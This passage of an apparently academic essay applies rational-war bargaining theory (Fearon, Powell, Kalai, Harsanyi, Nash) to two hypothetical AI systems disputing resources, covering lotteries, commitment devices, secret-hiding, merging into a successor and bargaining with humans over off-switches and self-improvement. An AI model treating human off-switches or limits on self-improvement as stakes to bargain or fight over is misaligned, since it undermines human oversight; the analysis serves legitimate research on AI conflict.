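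Fully rational parties disagree only when one knows something that the other doesn't, but Fearon also describes two causes of disagreement among real leaders. Emotion may bias their estimates, for instance by leading them to believe that their own soldiers are braver, or their analysts may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because wars are so complex. A and B might avoid emotional bias more easily than people do, but A could still get better odds in the lottery by exaggerating its strength, just as it could get a larger share of a divisible stake.

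This objection isn't a reason to prefer some other settlement to a lottery, because when A's and B's goals are proportional, overconfidence that rules out every coin would also rule out every split. A and B could even hold a draw without agreeing on the odds, by running a detailed simulation of their war and giving the unit to the side that wins it. If each believed that it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 0.72 from the real war and 0.9 from an accurate simulation. Both would therefore accept the simulation, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

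Both systems would have to give the simulation accurate information about their weapons and plans. Each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and an honest system might show its rival where to attack if the two later fought anyway. They would need a simulator that could verify what it received and keep each side's information secret from the other, and building one might be harder than settling the original dispute.

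### Agents that don't go by averages

The calculations assume that A and B choose whatever gives them the highest average utility. People often don't, and the choices of some small language models fit no utility function well. If A didn't judge gambles by their average utility, the table above would not show whether it would prefer a lottery or a split.

Choosing a draw over war requires much less. The draw with matching odds gives A the same chance of winning as the war, a better prize if it wins, and an outcome no worse if it loses. An agent only has to prefer a better prize at the same odds, which almost any reasonable way of judging gambles implies. One exception is an agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome. It would see no difference between the draw and the war, because losing either leaves it with nothing. But it would accept a tiny guaranteed share in place of either,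 so it is easy to satisfy if the stake can be divided at all.

An agent might also care how it wins. Fearon notes that war always wastes something unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake. A party might also find it degrading to leave a holy place to chance. The surveys of Israelis and Palestinians tested offers of money and symbolic concessions, not lotteries, so they don't show how many people would refuse a draw for this reason. A system that wants only copies of a file wouldn't object on these grounds, because the copies are the same however it gets the disks.

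### Why states hardly ever draw lots

If a lottery is always better than war, one would expect governments to have used lotteries more often. Fearon's only example of rivals drawing lots is the Sicilian Mafia's allocation of construction contracts, which he takes from a study by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. New contracts keep coming up, so a family that loses one draw can gain by respecting the result and taking part in the next. A and B would have no next draw if the unit were everything within reach.

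Lotteries settle some important questions within countries. In January 2018, Virginia election officials drew a name from a bowl to decide a tied race for a seat in the state's House of Delegates, and the draw also decided whether Republicans kept their majority there. Conditions were unusually favorable for a lottery because the tie made even odds the natural choice, state law required the draw, and neither candidate had an army to resist the result.

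Fearon thinks that domestic politics is usually what keeps states from creating intermediate settlements. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. Later leaders could not trade territory so freely, and Fearon contrasts the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe in 1815, with the negotiations after the First World War. A president who lost a province on a coin toss would probably lose office soon after. But domestic politics can't be the whole explanation, because we would then expect the earlier princes to have sometimes tossed a coin for provinces, and the deals Fearon mentions from their time are sales and partitions.

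States may rarely use lotteries partly because a lottery is seldom their best option. Most leaders are cautious and most stakes can be divided or compensated for, so they usually prefer a sure share to a gamble with the same average value. A lottery is most attractive to parties that have increasing returns or a stake that leaves nothing to compensate the loser with, and states rarely have either. The rarity of lotteries in history is therefore weak evidence about how well one would work for two AI systems that had both.

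Disagreement about the odds probably prevents some lotteries too, but it should matter less as a war goes on. Powell cites Fearon's later research on civil wars, which found that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination quite well. They could then agree on the odds and stop fighting. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Many of those disputes could presumably have been settled even without a lottery, so the two sides didn't keep fighting simply because they hadn't thought of one. Powell's explanation is that neither side could trust the other to keep an agreement.

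## Making the loser accept the result

Suppose A and B toss a fair coin for a unit they can't divide, and A wins. Before the toss, B expected 0.5 from it and 0.4 from a war. Now B holds nothing, but a war is still worth 0.4 to it, because it has as many weapons as before. B therefore does better by attacking than by accepting the result.

Both systems can foresee this. If the loser always attacks, the draw only postpones the war. Each system then expects 0.4 from the draw instead of 0.5, so they gain nothing by holding it.

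In Powell's model, the loser of a war can't reject the result because the winner eliminates it. This is a strong assumption. If the loser could recover and fight again, war, like a coin toss, wouldn't settle the dispute, and it would be worth less than 0.4 to each side. But even a war that only weakens the loser makes a second attack less attractive, which a coin toss doesn't do.

### A missing division or a missing promise?

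Powell classifies an indivisible stake as a commitment problem because A and B both prefer the draw to war but can't trust the loser to accept the result. He concludes that rational parties fight for two reasons, private information and commitment problems, and that indivisibility isn't a separate one.

The indivisible stake still matters. If A and B can split the unit evenly, neither has to promise anything, because each holds 0.5 and would expect only 0.4 from attacking. A draw for the whole unit leaves nothing for the loser, who would then gain by attacking. Powell is right that indivisibility can't explain the war alone, but in this case the inability to commit can't either, because removing either one would prevent the war.

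Powell warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if the cases have nothing in common except that nobody enforces agreements. He avoids this for several other commitment problems by showing that they all involve a large, rapid shift in power. A lost coin toss doesn't obviously involve such a shift. B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 both before and after the toss, which changes only how much B has to lose.

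### What would hold the loser to the result

The loser will accept the result if it keeps at least as much as it could expect from fighting. Let c be the share it keeps, q its chance of winning a war after the draw, and K any penalty it suffers for attacking, whether or not it wins. It accepts when

c ≥ q(1 − d) − K.

After a draw for everything, c and K are 0 and q is 0.5, so the loser is 0.4 short.

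A penalty above 0.4 would deter it. A stronger third party could impose one, but there may be no such party, and if A and B claim everything within reach, they have nothing else to forfeit. The prize itself might serve as security. If A wins a machine, it could rig the machine to destroy itself if B captures it, so that B would gain nothing by winning a war. The threat is fairly believable, because A would have no further use for the machine if it were about to be eliminated. But B might find a way to disable the mechanism, and a false alarm would destroy the machine for nothing.

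A consolation share of 0.4 would also satisfy the loser. But if the stake leaves that much to give, A and B don't need a draw, since one can take the machine and compensate the other. A smaller share still reduces the penalty needed. If the machine makes up 0.7 of the total, the loser keeps 0.3 and is only 0.1 short, so a penalty just above 0.1 is enough.

Sometimes winning the prize also makes the winner stronger. If the winner's ownership of the machine reduced the loser's chance of winning a war to 0.375, the loser would expect 0.3 from fighting, which is no more than the 0.3 it keeps by accepting the result. But without a penalty, a loser that keeps nothing gains by fighting unless its chance of winning is zero, so the winner would have to disarm it completely.

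B won't hand over its weapons after losing, for the same reason it won't hand over the unit. Before the draw, both systems would have to give control of their weapons to a mechanism that releases them to the winner. They would have to trust the mechanism, and either could win everything by seizing it. Destroying equal numbers of weapons beforehand wouldn't solve the problem, because each system would still have an even chance of winning a war.

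A and B might also hold many small draws instead of one large one, as Mafia families apparently did with their contracts. Suppose they draw each year for the use of the machine, and the coming year's use is worth a tenth of the machine's total value. The loser of this year's draw still expects half of the remaining nine tenths, or 0.45, which is more than it expects from war. It will accept the result as long as the current draw decides no more than a fifth of the total value.

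This works only if the winner of one draw can't use its prize to eliminate the loser. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation can't deter betrayal, because the victim won't be alive to retaliate.

### Stakes that make their owner stronger

A and B could divide computing capacity almost as finely as they liked, but it might also help its owner win a war. If B gives some up, it becomes weaker, and A can use its new strength to demand more. Territory often has the same effect. The standard example is the Golan Heights in the 1967 Six Day War between Israel and its neighbors, including Syria. Whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage, so a compromise over the territory would also have affected who would win the next war. Powell takes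 this example from Fearon, and Goldstein uses it too, although he mistakenly names Lebanon, rather than Syria, as Israel's opponent there.

Such demands needn't end in war. As Powell explains, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) found that rational parties never fight over such a stake if small concessions bring only small changes in strength. One side keeps demanding a little more, each time asking for the most the other will accept without fighting.

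Suppose the unit is a stream of benefits that A and B divide again in every round. Each system's chance of winning a war equals its share of the computing capacity, and benefits one round later are worth nine tenths as much. The systems start with half each. In every round A can demand more, and B must either accept or fight. A can then take about 2.4 per cent of B's remaining share each time, which leaves B with about a quarter of the total after 28 rounds and eventually with almost nothing. B never fights, because at the start its shrinking stream of benefits is worth 0.4 of the whole to it, exactly as much as a war.

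Sudden changes in strength are more dangerous. Suppose A's chance of winning is p now and will be p + D from the next round on, and both systems are so patient that a single round hardly matters. After the change, A will accept no less than (p + D)(1 − d), which leaves B at most 1 − (p + D)(1 − d). If B attacks now, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d). B prefers to attack now if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + D)(1 − d),

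which simplifies to Powell's condition, D(1 − d) > d.

So D must exceed 0.25 when d is 0.2. If A's chance were about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, A would afterwards insist on at least 0.64, leaving B at most 0.36. B expects 0.4 from a war today, so it would attack. If A's chance were to rise only to 0.7, B could still hope to keep 0.44 and would have less reason to attack.

This calculation assumes that A will settle for the least it would accept. If A makes the offers after it has grown stronger, it can leave B with only what B could then expect from fighting. Even a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce B's share to 0.32, so B would rather fight at once. Powell finds that it also matters who makes the offers when a concession causes the jump in strength. A jump of any size can lead to war between very patient parties if the side that gains strength makes the demands, but the jump has to be at least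 d/(1 − d), again 0.25 in the example, if the side that concedes makes the offers.

In these cases B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon makes this point about declining states, and gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with Austria's, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk one.

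Goldstein applies the argument to humans and AI. He expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps much faster if the systems begin to improve themselves. Humans might want to forbid self-improvement, and he sees no obvious compromise, because even a little improvement would make the AI a little stronger. This seems too pessimistic if the improvements are gradual. Goldstein himself cites Fearon's finding that rational parties may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power, and he considers sudden new abilities among the most dangerous developments. A sudden improvement on a test may not raise an AI's chance of winning a war by as much, but humans would have to know this before they could safely permit the improvement.

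His other example is an off-switch, which is harder to concede gradually. If B could switch A off, B's chance of winning would rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, twice the increase that makes war unavoidable in the example. Giving each system a switch for the other would restore the balance but reward whichever pressed first. According to Powell, no division is safe from attack once a side's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if its rival does by more than d/(1 − d). That limit is 0.25 here, and two reliable off-switches would create a gap of nearly 1.

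A and B have a better option if the power comes from software. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can keep its rival from attacking. European powers sometimes did something similar by letting others make compensating gains. A state loses any land it gives up, but A can give B a copy of an improved program and keep using its own. If the improvement would have raised A's chance of winning to 0.8, sharing it could bring the odds back to even. B would still have to check that the copy was complete and that A hadn't hidden anything harmful in it.

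### The cost of guarding a settlement

Even if nobody's strength changes, A and B may fight because guarding a settlement for ever would cost more than a war. Powell includes this cost in a version of the model where each side must spend part of its resources on arms to deter an attack. Let m_A and m_B be the fractions of the unit that A and B spend in every round. Let g be A's chance of winning if A builds up its forces and attacks, minus its chance if B does so. For very patient parties, at least one side prefers war if

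d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d)g.

Suppose A and B each spend 0.08 on guarding the peace, and a sudden build-up would raise the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.54. Then g is 0.08 and the right-hand side comes to 0.224. Each system has 0.42 left to use in peacetime but expects 0.54 × 0.8, or about 0.43, from attacking. Both would therefore rather fight, even though their combined spending of 0.16 is less than the 0.2 that a war would destroy.

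Powell's historical example is a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could do it, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. The letter is evidence that a leader took this reasoning seriously, but not that the reasoning causes wars, because the United States didn't start one.

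The resources spent on guarding matter most for arrangements that have to last. When A and B take turns with a machine or share its output, each must be able to stop the other from seizing it, for as long as the machine runs. If they could bind themselves to the arrangement, they could save most of these resources.

### Could AI systems bind themselves to a draw?

A government can't do much to stop its successors from breaking a treaty, but an AI system might be able to change itself so that it will keep one. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, might make such commitments. A system could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood the system's commitments, or the two could build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Before a draw, A and B would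 each have to install a rule that made it give up the unit if it lost.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves how much commitments of this kind could achieve in principle. It studies "commitment devices", which choose a player's action based on the device the other player has chosen. For instance, a divorcing couple might hire lawyers who cooperate with lawyers of their own kind and are aggressive towards all others. Each spouse then has a reason to hire such a lawyer, because hiring any other kind would make the opposing lawyer aggressive.

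One of their games closely resembles the dispute between A and B. The table shows its payoffs with A and B as the players, listing A's first.

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does. If they tossed a fair coin and the loser relinquished, each would have an expected payoff of 5. But a mediator who only announced the result couldn't get the loser to relinquish, because the loser would get 2 by fighting and nothing by obeying.

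In the solution by Kalai and colleagues, each player gives its device three things: a lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same lottery, the devices combine the two numbers to pick the winner, much as in the coin toss by telephone, and then carry out both players' actions, including the loser's. If the lotteries differ, each device takes its fallback action, which in this game is to fight. A player that refuses to take part therefore gets no more than 2, while one that takes part expects 5.

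The theorem covers every game in which two players each choose from a finite number of actions. For any such game, a set of devices lets the players reach every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. These outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both players remain free to play without a device. For A and B, this covers any draw that gives A between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of winning.

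Kalai and colleagues caution that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. B needs a reason to believe that A's device will still control A after A has lost, and the theorem assumes this. The assumption matters less in another of their examples, where two people want the same indivisible item, such as custody of a child. Whoever yields gets 2, and both get nothing if both insist, so the loser of a coin toss would accept the result without being forced to. A and B need a device that can control the loser because the loser of their draw would still gain by fighting.

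Clifton uses the theorem to argue for a nearly complete list of reasons why rational agents might end up in a conflict they would all have preferred to avoid. The list includes private information that agents can't or won't disclose, an inability to commit, and, as a separate item, "indivisibility and inability to randomize". The last item seems to bring back the cause that Powell had removed.

Powell and Clifton disagree less than they seem to. Powell assumes that the parties could hold a lottery, while Clifton's separate item covers parties that could keep an agreement but have no way to draw lots. Clifton treats a dispute between two countries that want to draw lots for a holy site as a commitment problem, because the loser has no reason to concede. Two AI systems that could exchange messages and bind themselves to an agreement could almost certainly draw lots fairly, unless one suspected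 the other of being able to break the cryptography, so few of their disputes would belong under the separate item.

A and B may also need to reveal secrets to set the odds. In Clifton's example, one side reveals its military strength together with a secret technology, but only if the other commits not to use what it learns about the technology. The two sides then use the disclosed information to set the odds of a lottery. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information and gives examples where such conditional disclosure achieves an efficient outcome but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

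### Systems that can fight before they can commit

Clifton doubts that early AGI systems would have these abilities when they needed them. They might be able to start a destructive war long before they could inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. Until then, they might be little better than humans at solving commitment problems.

Becoming trustworthy could also weaken a system's military position. If A spends months making itself easier to inspect while B builds weapons, A's chance of winning a war might drop to 0.35. B would then expect 0.52 from fighting, more than the 0.5 it would expect from a fair coin toss, so it would refuse the toss. A may foresee this and build weapons too, although both systems would prefer a world in which each could verify the other's commitments.

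More capable systems might still find verification difficult. Clifton imagines two vast AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. This scenario is speculative, but A and B could face the same problem on a smaller scale. B must check every part of A that could lead A to attack after losing the draw, because missing even one could be enough to allow an attack.

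Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton points out that a system whose commitments are more believable may also make more threats, some of which it will have to carry out.

### When both sides commit to different things

Perfectly reliable commitments create a further problem if A and B each commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. A might insist on a lottery that gives it the same chance, while B insists on Nash's rule, which gives A 66 per cent. Both would do better under either lottery than in a war. But if each has irrevocably committed to fight unless it gets its own version, they will go to war even though the two lotteries differ by only four percentage points.

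The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AI systems built by different developers could easily follow incompatible rules of this sort. It cites experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The average offer from Western university students was usually 42 to 48 per cent, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. This is evidence that people in different places learn different ideas of a fair division, and AI systems with different training might too. The Center expects developers to be better placed to prevent such clashes, partly because they don't yet know which rule would favour them.

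*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such clashes could arise. In the first of the model's two phases, each system can commit to limits on how it will bargain, try to find out what the other has committed to, or prepare in some other way. By the start of the second, each has settled on a bargaining program and knows the other's. The programs then make their demands and state what their systems will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource. If the programs have locked in incompatible demands, each system carries out its stated response, which may mean going to war.

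A program can take the other side's program into account. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a system demands everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Such programs can avoid some clashes that fixed demands would cause. They can also give a system a reason to close its channels of information, so that its rival can't gain by committing first. This is risky because the rival may do the same.

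A and B can end up at war in this way even if both calculate correctly from their own beliefs. Suppose each can lock in a demand for either a 50 or a 58 per cent chance of winning the draw, and fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other is still flexible and would accept 42 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it has already committed to an even draw. Demanding 58 per cent is then worth 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.53, more than the 0.5 from demanding an even draw. So both demand 58 per cent, and they fight because the two demands add up to more than 100 per cent.

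This explanation doesn't fit neatly into either of Powell's two categories. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has private information about such things as its strength. The systems clash because they have mistaken expectations about each other's commitments. Powell considers one kind of coordination failure, suggested to him by Fearon, in which the parties settle into an equilibrium that involves fighting although a peaceful one was available. He thinks this is at best a weak explanation without a theory of why they would settle there. DiGiovanni avoids that objection by not assuming that the systems reach an equilibrium. But the model is only a sketch, and it includes no estimate of how likely such a clash would be.

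Clifton suggests that systems could reduce the danger by committing to a backup procedure in case their main commitments conflict. A and B might agree to toss a fair coin instead of fighting if their demands clash. Each would then expect 0.5 from a clash instead of 0.4. Both would probably demand 58 per cent, since they would no longer lose anything by trying, and they would end up tossing the coin. That would be a good outcome, but it requires them to choose the same backup procedure before they lock in their demands. If A holds out for one that gives it a 55 per cent chance, they face what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls "incompatibility problems all the way down", because they have to bargain over the backup as well, and that can fail for the same reasons.

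## Merging two goals into one agent

The loser of a draw is dangerous because it still exists and has its weapons. A and B could avoid having a loser if neither existed after the settlement. They would build a merged agent, which is a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals. They would then give it everything they own and shut down.

### The values handshake

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this kind of merger in *trade or merge?* (2008), where he compared AI systems with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners then have to watch managers who have interests of their own. Two AI systems could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. It would have no other interests, so they would need to check it only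 once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing rival runs. He speculated that whole societies of AI systems might merge in this way.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a similar account, quoted on the LessWrong page *values handshakes*. In his example, an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves as a single successor that aims for a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The successor can use each resource for the product that resource suits better, without trading, and it deals with outsiders as one agent.

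For A and B, a merger would have six steps.

1. They disclose their goals to each other.
2. They put both goals on a common scale, because nobody can add a number of file copies to a number of digits of pi.
3. They choose weights, w for A's goal and 1 − w for B's.
4. They build the successor together, and each checks that it pursues the agreed sum.
5. They hand over their resources, including their weapons.
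6. They shut down.

Dai also considered systems that stay separate but each adopt the same weighted combination of their goals. The weights would have to match, because Treutlein shows that parties who maximise different weighted sums can miss exchanges that would benefit both. Someone would also have to verify that both sides really changed. Dai suggested a trusted third party for this, but pointed out that the last two groups left wouldn't have one. A and B are in that position, so a joint successor suits them better.

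### Why a weighted sum?

The usual justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi was asking how to judge what is good for a society, but his reasoning also applies to a successor. Suppose that A, B and the successor all choose by expected utility and agree about probabilities. Suppose also that the successor is indifferent between two gambles whenever A and B both are, and prefers one gamble to another whenever the first is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Economists call this last condition the ex-ante Pareto principle. Then the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of A's and B's.

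Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this with gambles over fruit, and the same steps work for A and B. Let U(a, b) be the successor's utility when A's utility is a and B's is b, on scales from 0 to 1, and set U(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One leads to (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other leads to (a, 0) or (0, b). Both tosses give A an even chance of a and B an even chance of b, so the successor must be indifferent between them:

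½U(a, b) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b).

For A, the outcome (a, 0) is exactly as good as a gamble that leads to (1, 0) with probability a and to (0, 0) otherwise. B gets nothing either way. So U(a, 0) must equal a × U(1, 0), and in the same way U(0, b) must equal b × U(0, 1). If we write w_A for U(1, 0) and w_B for U(0, 1), we get

U(a, b) = w_A a + w_B b.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about an AI serving many people, warns that any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. Suppose the stake is one machine that only A or B can have, and they try to protect both goals by making their successor's utility the lower of their two utilities. Whoever gets the machine, the other has 0, so the successor would be indifferent between awarding the machine and destroying it, even though A and B would each value a fair draw for it at 0.5.

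The derivation assumes that every combination of a and b is possible, including one in which both systems get all they want. *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists this as a separate assumption of the theorem. It fails here because A and B can't both have the whole unit. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem holds without this assumption, but more than one set of weights may then describe the same preferences.

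Treutlein points out that the theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. They depend on the scales, which are arbitrary, since A would behave exactly the same if it multiplied all its utilities by ten. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that adding different people's goods directly is like adding lengths and masses. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore a single negotiation.

A weighted sum works well when A and B want different things. Suppose again that A values the machine at 0.7 and the rest of the unit at 0.3, while B values them at 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the machine adds 0.35 to the sum if the successor uses it for A's goal and 0.20 if it uses it for B's. The rest adds 0.15 if used for A's goal and 0.30 if used for B's. So the successor uses the machine for A's goal and everything else for B's, which is the exchange A and B would have wanted anyway. Any weight w on A's goal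 between about 0.36 and 0.67 gives the same result. But if A persuaded B to count A's utilities three times over, equal weights would have the same effect as setting w to 0.75, and B's goal would get nothing.

### What the sum does to a disputed stake

Now suppose both goals are proportional and A and B want exactly the same resources. If A's goal gets a share x, the successor's utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

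When the weight w on A's goal is above one half, the successor's score rises with A's share x all the way to 1, so the successor uses everything for A's goal. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and the two systems set w to 0.7 to reflect this. Giving A everything then scores 0.7, while a 70–30 split, or a lottery with those odds, scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. B would refuse to merge because it would get nothing from the merger and 0.24 from a war.

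A w of 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99 would give the successor the same preferences. At exactly 0.5, every division scores 0.5, so the successor has no preference among them and doesn't prefer a fair draw to simply giving everything to one side. No choice of w can make it want a 70–30 division. Alexander's 60–40 mix has the same problem if we read the numbers as weights on two proportional goals, because the successor would make only paperclips.

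Dai noticed a version of this problem less than two months after his original proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. Each gets 0 otherwise. A successor that maximised the sum of these utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference were tiny. The AI with the less likely goal could foresee this and would refuse to merge. Dai thought it should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50 per cent chance of success.

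Maximizing the sum can produce a compromise if the goals have diminishing returns. With square-root goals, equal weights lead to an even split, but a w of 0.7 gives A about 84 per cent of the unit, so the shares still needn't match the weights. With increasing returns, the successor never compromises. If each goal's value is the square of its share, then at equal weights an even split scores 0.25, while giving everything to either side scores 0.5.

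*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly so that a weighted sum can pick out a particular compromise. This works for a divisible unit. If we change each proportional goal from x to x − 0.05x², a w of about 0.51 gives A 70 per cent. But the weights have to be very precise, since a w of 0.53 gives A everything. The adjustment doesn't help with a machine that only one system can have, because there are only two outcomes, and the successor's utility for a draw between them is an average of its utilities for each, however we adjust the goals.

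A and B must therefore settle the odds separately. They could give their goals equal weight and add a written rule that the successor must draw lots at 70–30 odds whenever its best options tie. The successor would lose nothing by following this rule. But if the machine were 1 per cent more useful for A's goal than for B's, there would be no tie, and A would get the machine for certain.

A more reliable solution is to write the draw into the successor's goal. Before the merger, A and B could fix a random number between 0 and 99 that neither can yet see, using the kind of protocol that lets two people toss a coin by telephone. The successor's goal would be to pursue A's goal if the number is below 70 and B's goal otherwise. This successor still maximises average utility, and it has every reason to respect the result, which determines which goal it pursues. The number has to stay hidden until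 both systems have handed over their weapons, because a system that knew it had lost would keep its weapons.

A and B should use this rule only for what they can't settle by exchange. When they value the machine differently, a fair draw for everything would be worth 0.5 to each, which is less than either gets from the exchange.

### Nash's rule and Diamond's objection

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers often cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason for AI systems to add up people's preferences. It argues that other rules may often work better in practice, even for those who accept the sum as an ideal. One alternative for A and B is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division or draw that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over war.

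In the running example, war is worth 0.4 to each side. If A gets the unit with probability q, the product is

(q − 0.4)(1 − q − 0.4) = (q − 0.4)(0.6 − q).

The product is highest at q = 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, where it equals 0.01. At q = 0.45 it is 0.0075. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, the bargaining range runs from 0.56 to 0.76 and the rule picks 0.66, as before. A and B don't need a common utility scale to use this rule. If A measured its utility in file copies, and all its numbers were a trillion times larger, every product would also be a trillion times larger, and the same q would still give the highest one.

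The table compares the rules for a divisible unit, with the same kind of goal on both sides.

| Goal | Sum with w = 0.5 | Sum with w = 0.7 | Nash's rule, if A has a 70% chance in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | No preference | Everything to A | A gets 0.66, as a share or as a chance |
| Diminishing returns (√x) | Even split | A gets 0.84 | A gets a share of 0.68 |
| Increasing returns (x²) | Everything to one side, no matter which | Everything to A | A gets a 63% chance of everything |

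Nash's rule reflects the balance of strength in every row, and it switches from a split to a draw when the goals make a draw appropriate. But a successor that followed it couldn't be maximising average utility. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, explains this with an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule requires the arbitrator to toss a coin rather than give the item outright to either person. But an arbitrator maximising average utility would value the toss at the average of the two outcomes, which can't be more than both of them. Dai had similarly concluded in 2008 that two "rational" AI systems might refuse to merge into a rational successor but agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

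The economist Peter Diamond raised this conflict as an objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose two people want the same item equally and have equal weights. Giving it to the first person and tossing a fair coin for it have the same score in Harsanyi's sum. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. On this view, judgements about a group shouldn't have to follow the axioms of expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify independence as the main axiom at issue. It requires that if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better.

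Peitler replies that a coin toss appeals to us partly for reasons we should set aside. People may like being treated equally in public, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To remove the first of these reasons, we should imagine an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. Peitler doubts that we would then still want to give up rationality for the toss. Peitler also quotes the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5 per cent of cases, so fairness evidently doesn't require equal outcomes.

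This is a reasonable answer to Diamond, and a system that cares only about file copies would have no objection to a secret toss. But A and B need a draw because each can fight if it expects too little, a reason Peitler doesn't discuss. If B knew that the successor would give the machine to A, it wouldn't hand over its weapons, however impartially the successor reasoned. If B couldn't predict the decision, the merger would amount to a draw from its point of view. This may also be why firms accept arbitration even though one side nearly always clearly loses.

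A and B can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by applying Nash's rule once themselves and building the result into the successor's goal. If the successor applied the rule again after A had won the toss, it would have the same two options as before and would toss again.

Peitler's own solution also adds the two parties' utilities, after scaling each to 0 if they fail to agree and 1 in the best deal the other side would accept. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, its scaled utility is (x − 0.56)/0.2 and B's is (0.76 − x)/0.2. These add up to 1 at every point in the bargaining range, so A and B still have to choose a point by other means. Peitler also allows unequal weights for unequal bargaining power, but any extra weight on A gives A 0.76 and leaves B with 0.24, no more than B would expect from a war.

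### When A and B have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also requires A and B to agree about probabilities, and Dai's second example shows how a merger can fail if they don't. Two AI systems find a safe with a combination lock. Each would gain 3 units of utility from the contents, and trying a combination costs a dollar that could otherwise buy 2 units. Each is 90 per cent sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Separately, each would try its guess, because the expected gain is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is more than 2. A successor with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, worth only 1.35 units, and would leave the safe closed. Both systems would therefore refuse to merge.

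Critch shows that a successor must judge A's prospects by A's beliefs and B's prospects by B's, rather than averaging their beliefs. Otherwise, there could be another deal that both would prefer. Each time the successor observes something, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that this party gave to the observation, so its priorities shift towards whoever predicts better. If A and B have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule becomes Harsanyi's fixed sum.

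Suppose A gives an event a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2, and their weights start equal. If the event happens, the successor multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.2. A's goal then counts four times as much as B's, so with proportional goals A gets the whole unit. If the event doesn't happen, B gets the whole unit. Each system thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so the arrangement is worth 0.8 to each, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin toss.

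This bet could prevent a war that no coin toss could. If each system believed it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, each would value fighting at 0.64 and refuse a fair toss. Both would accept the bet, provided they could observe the event it depends on without fighting.

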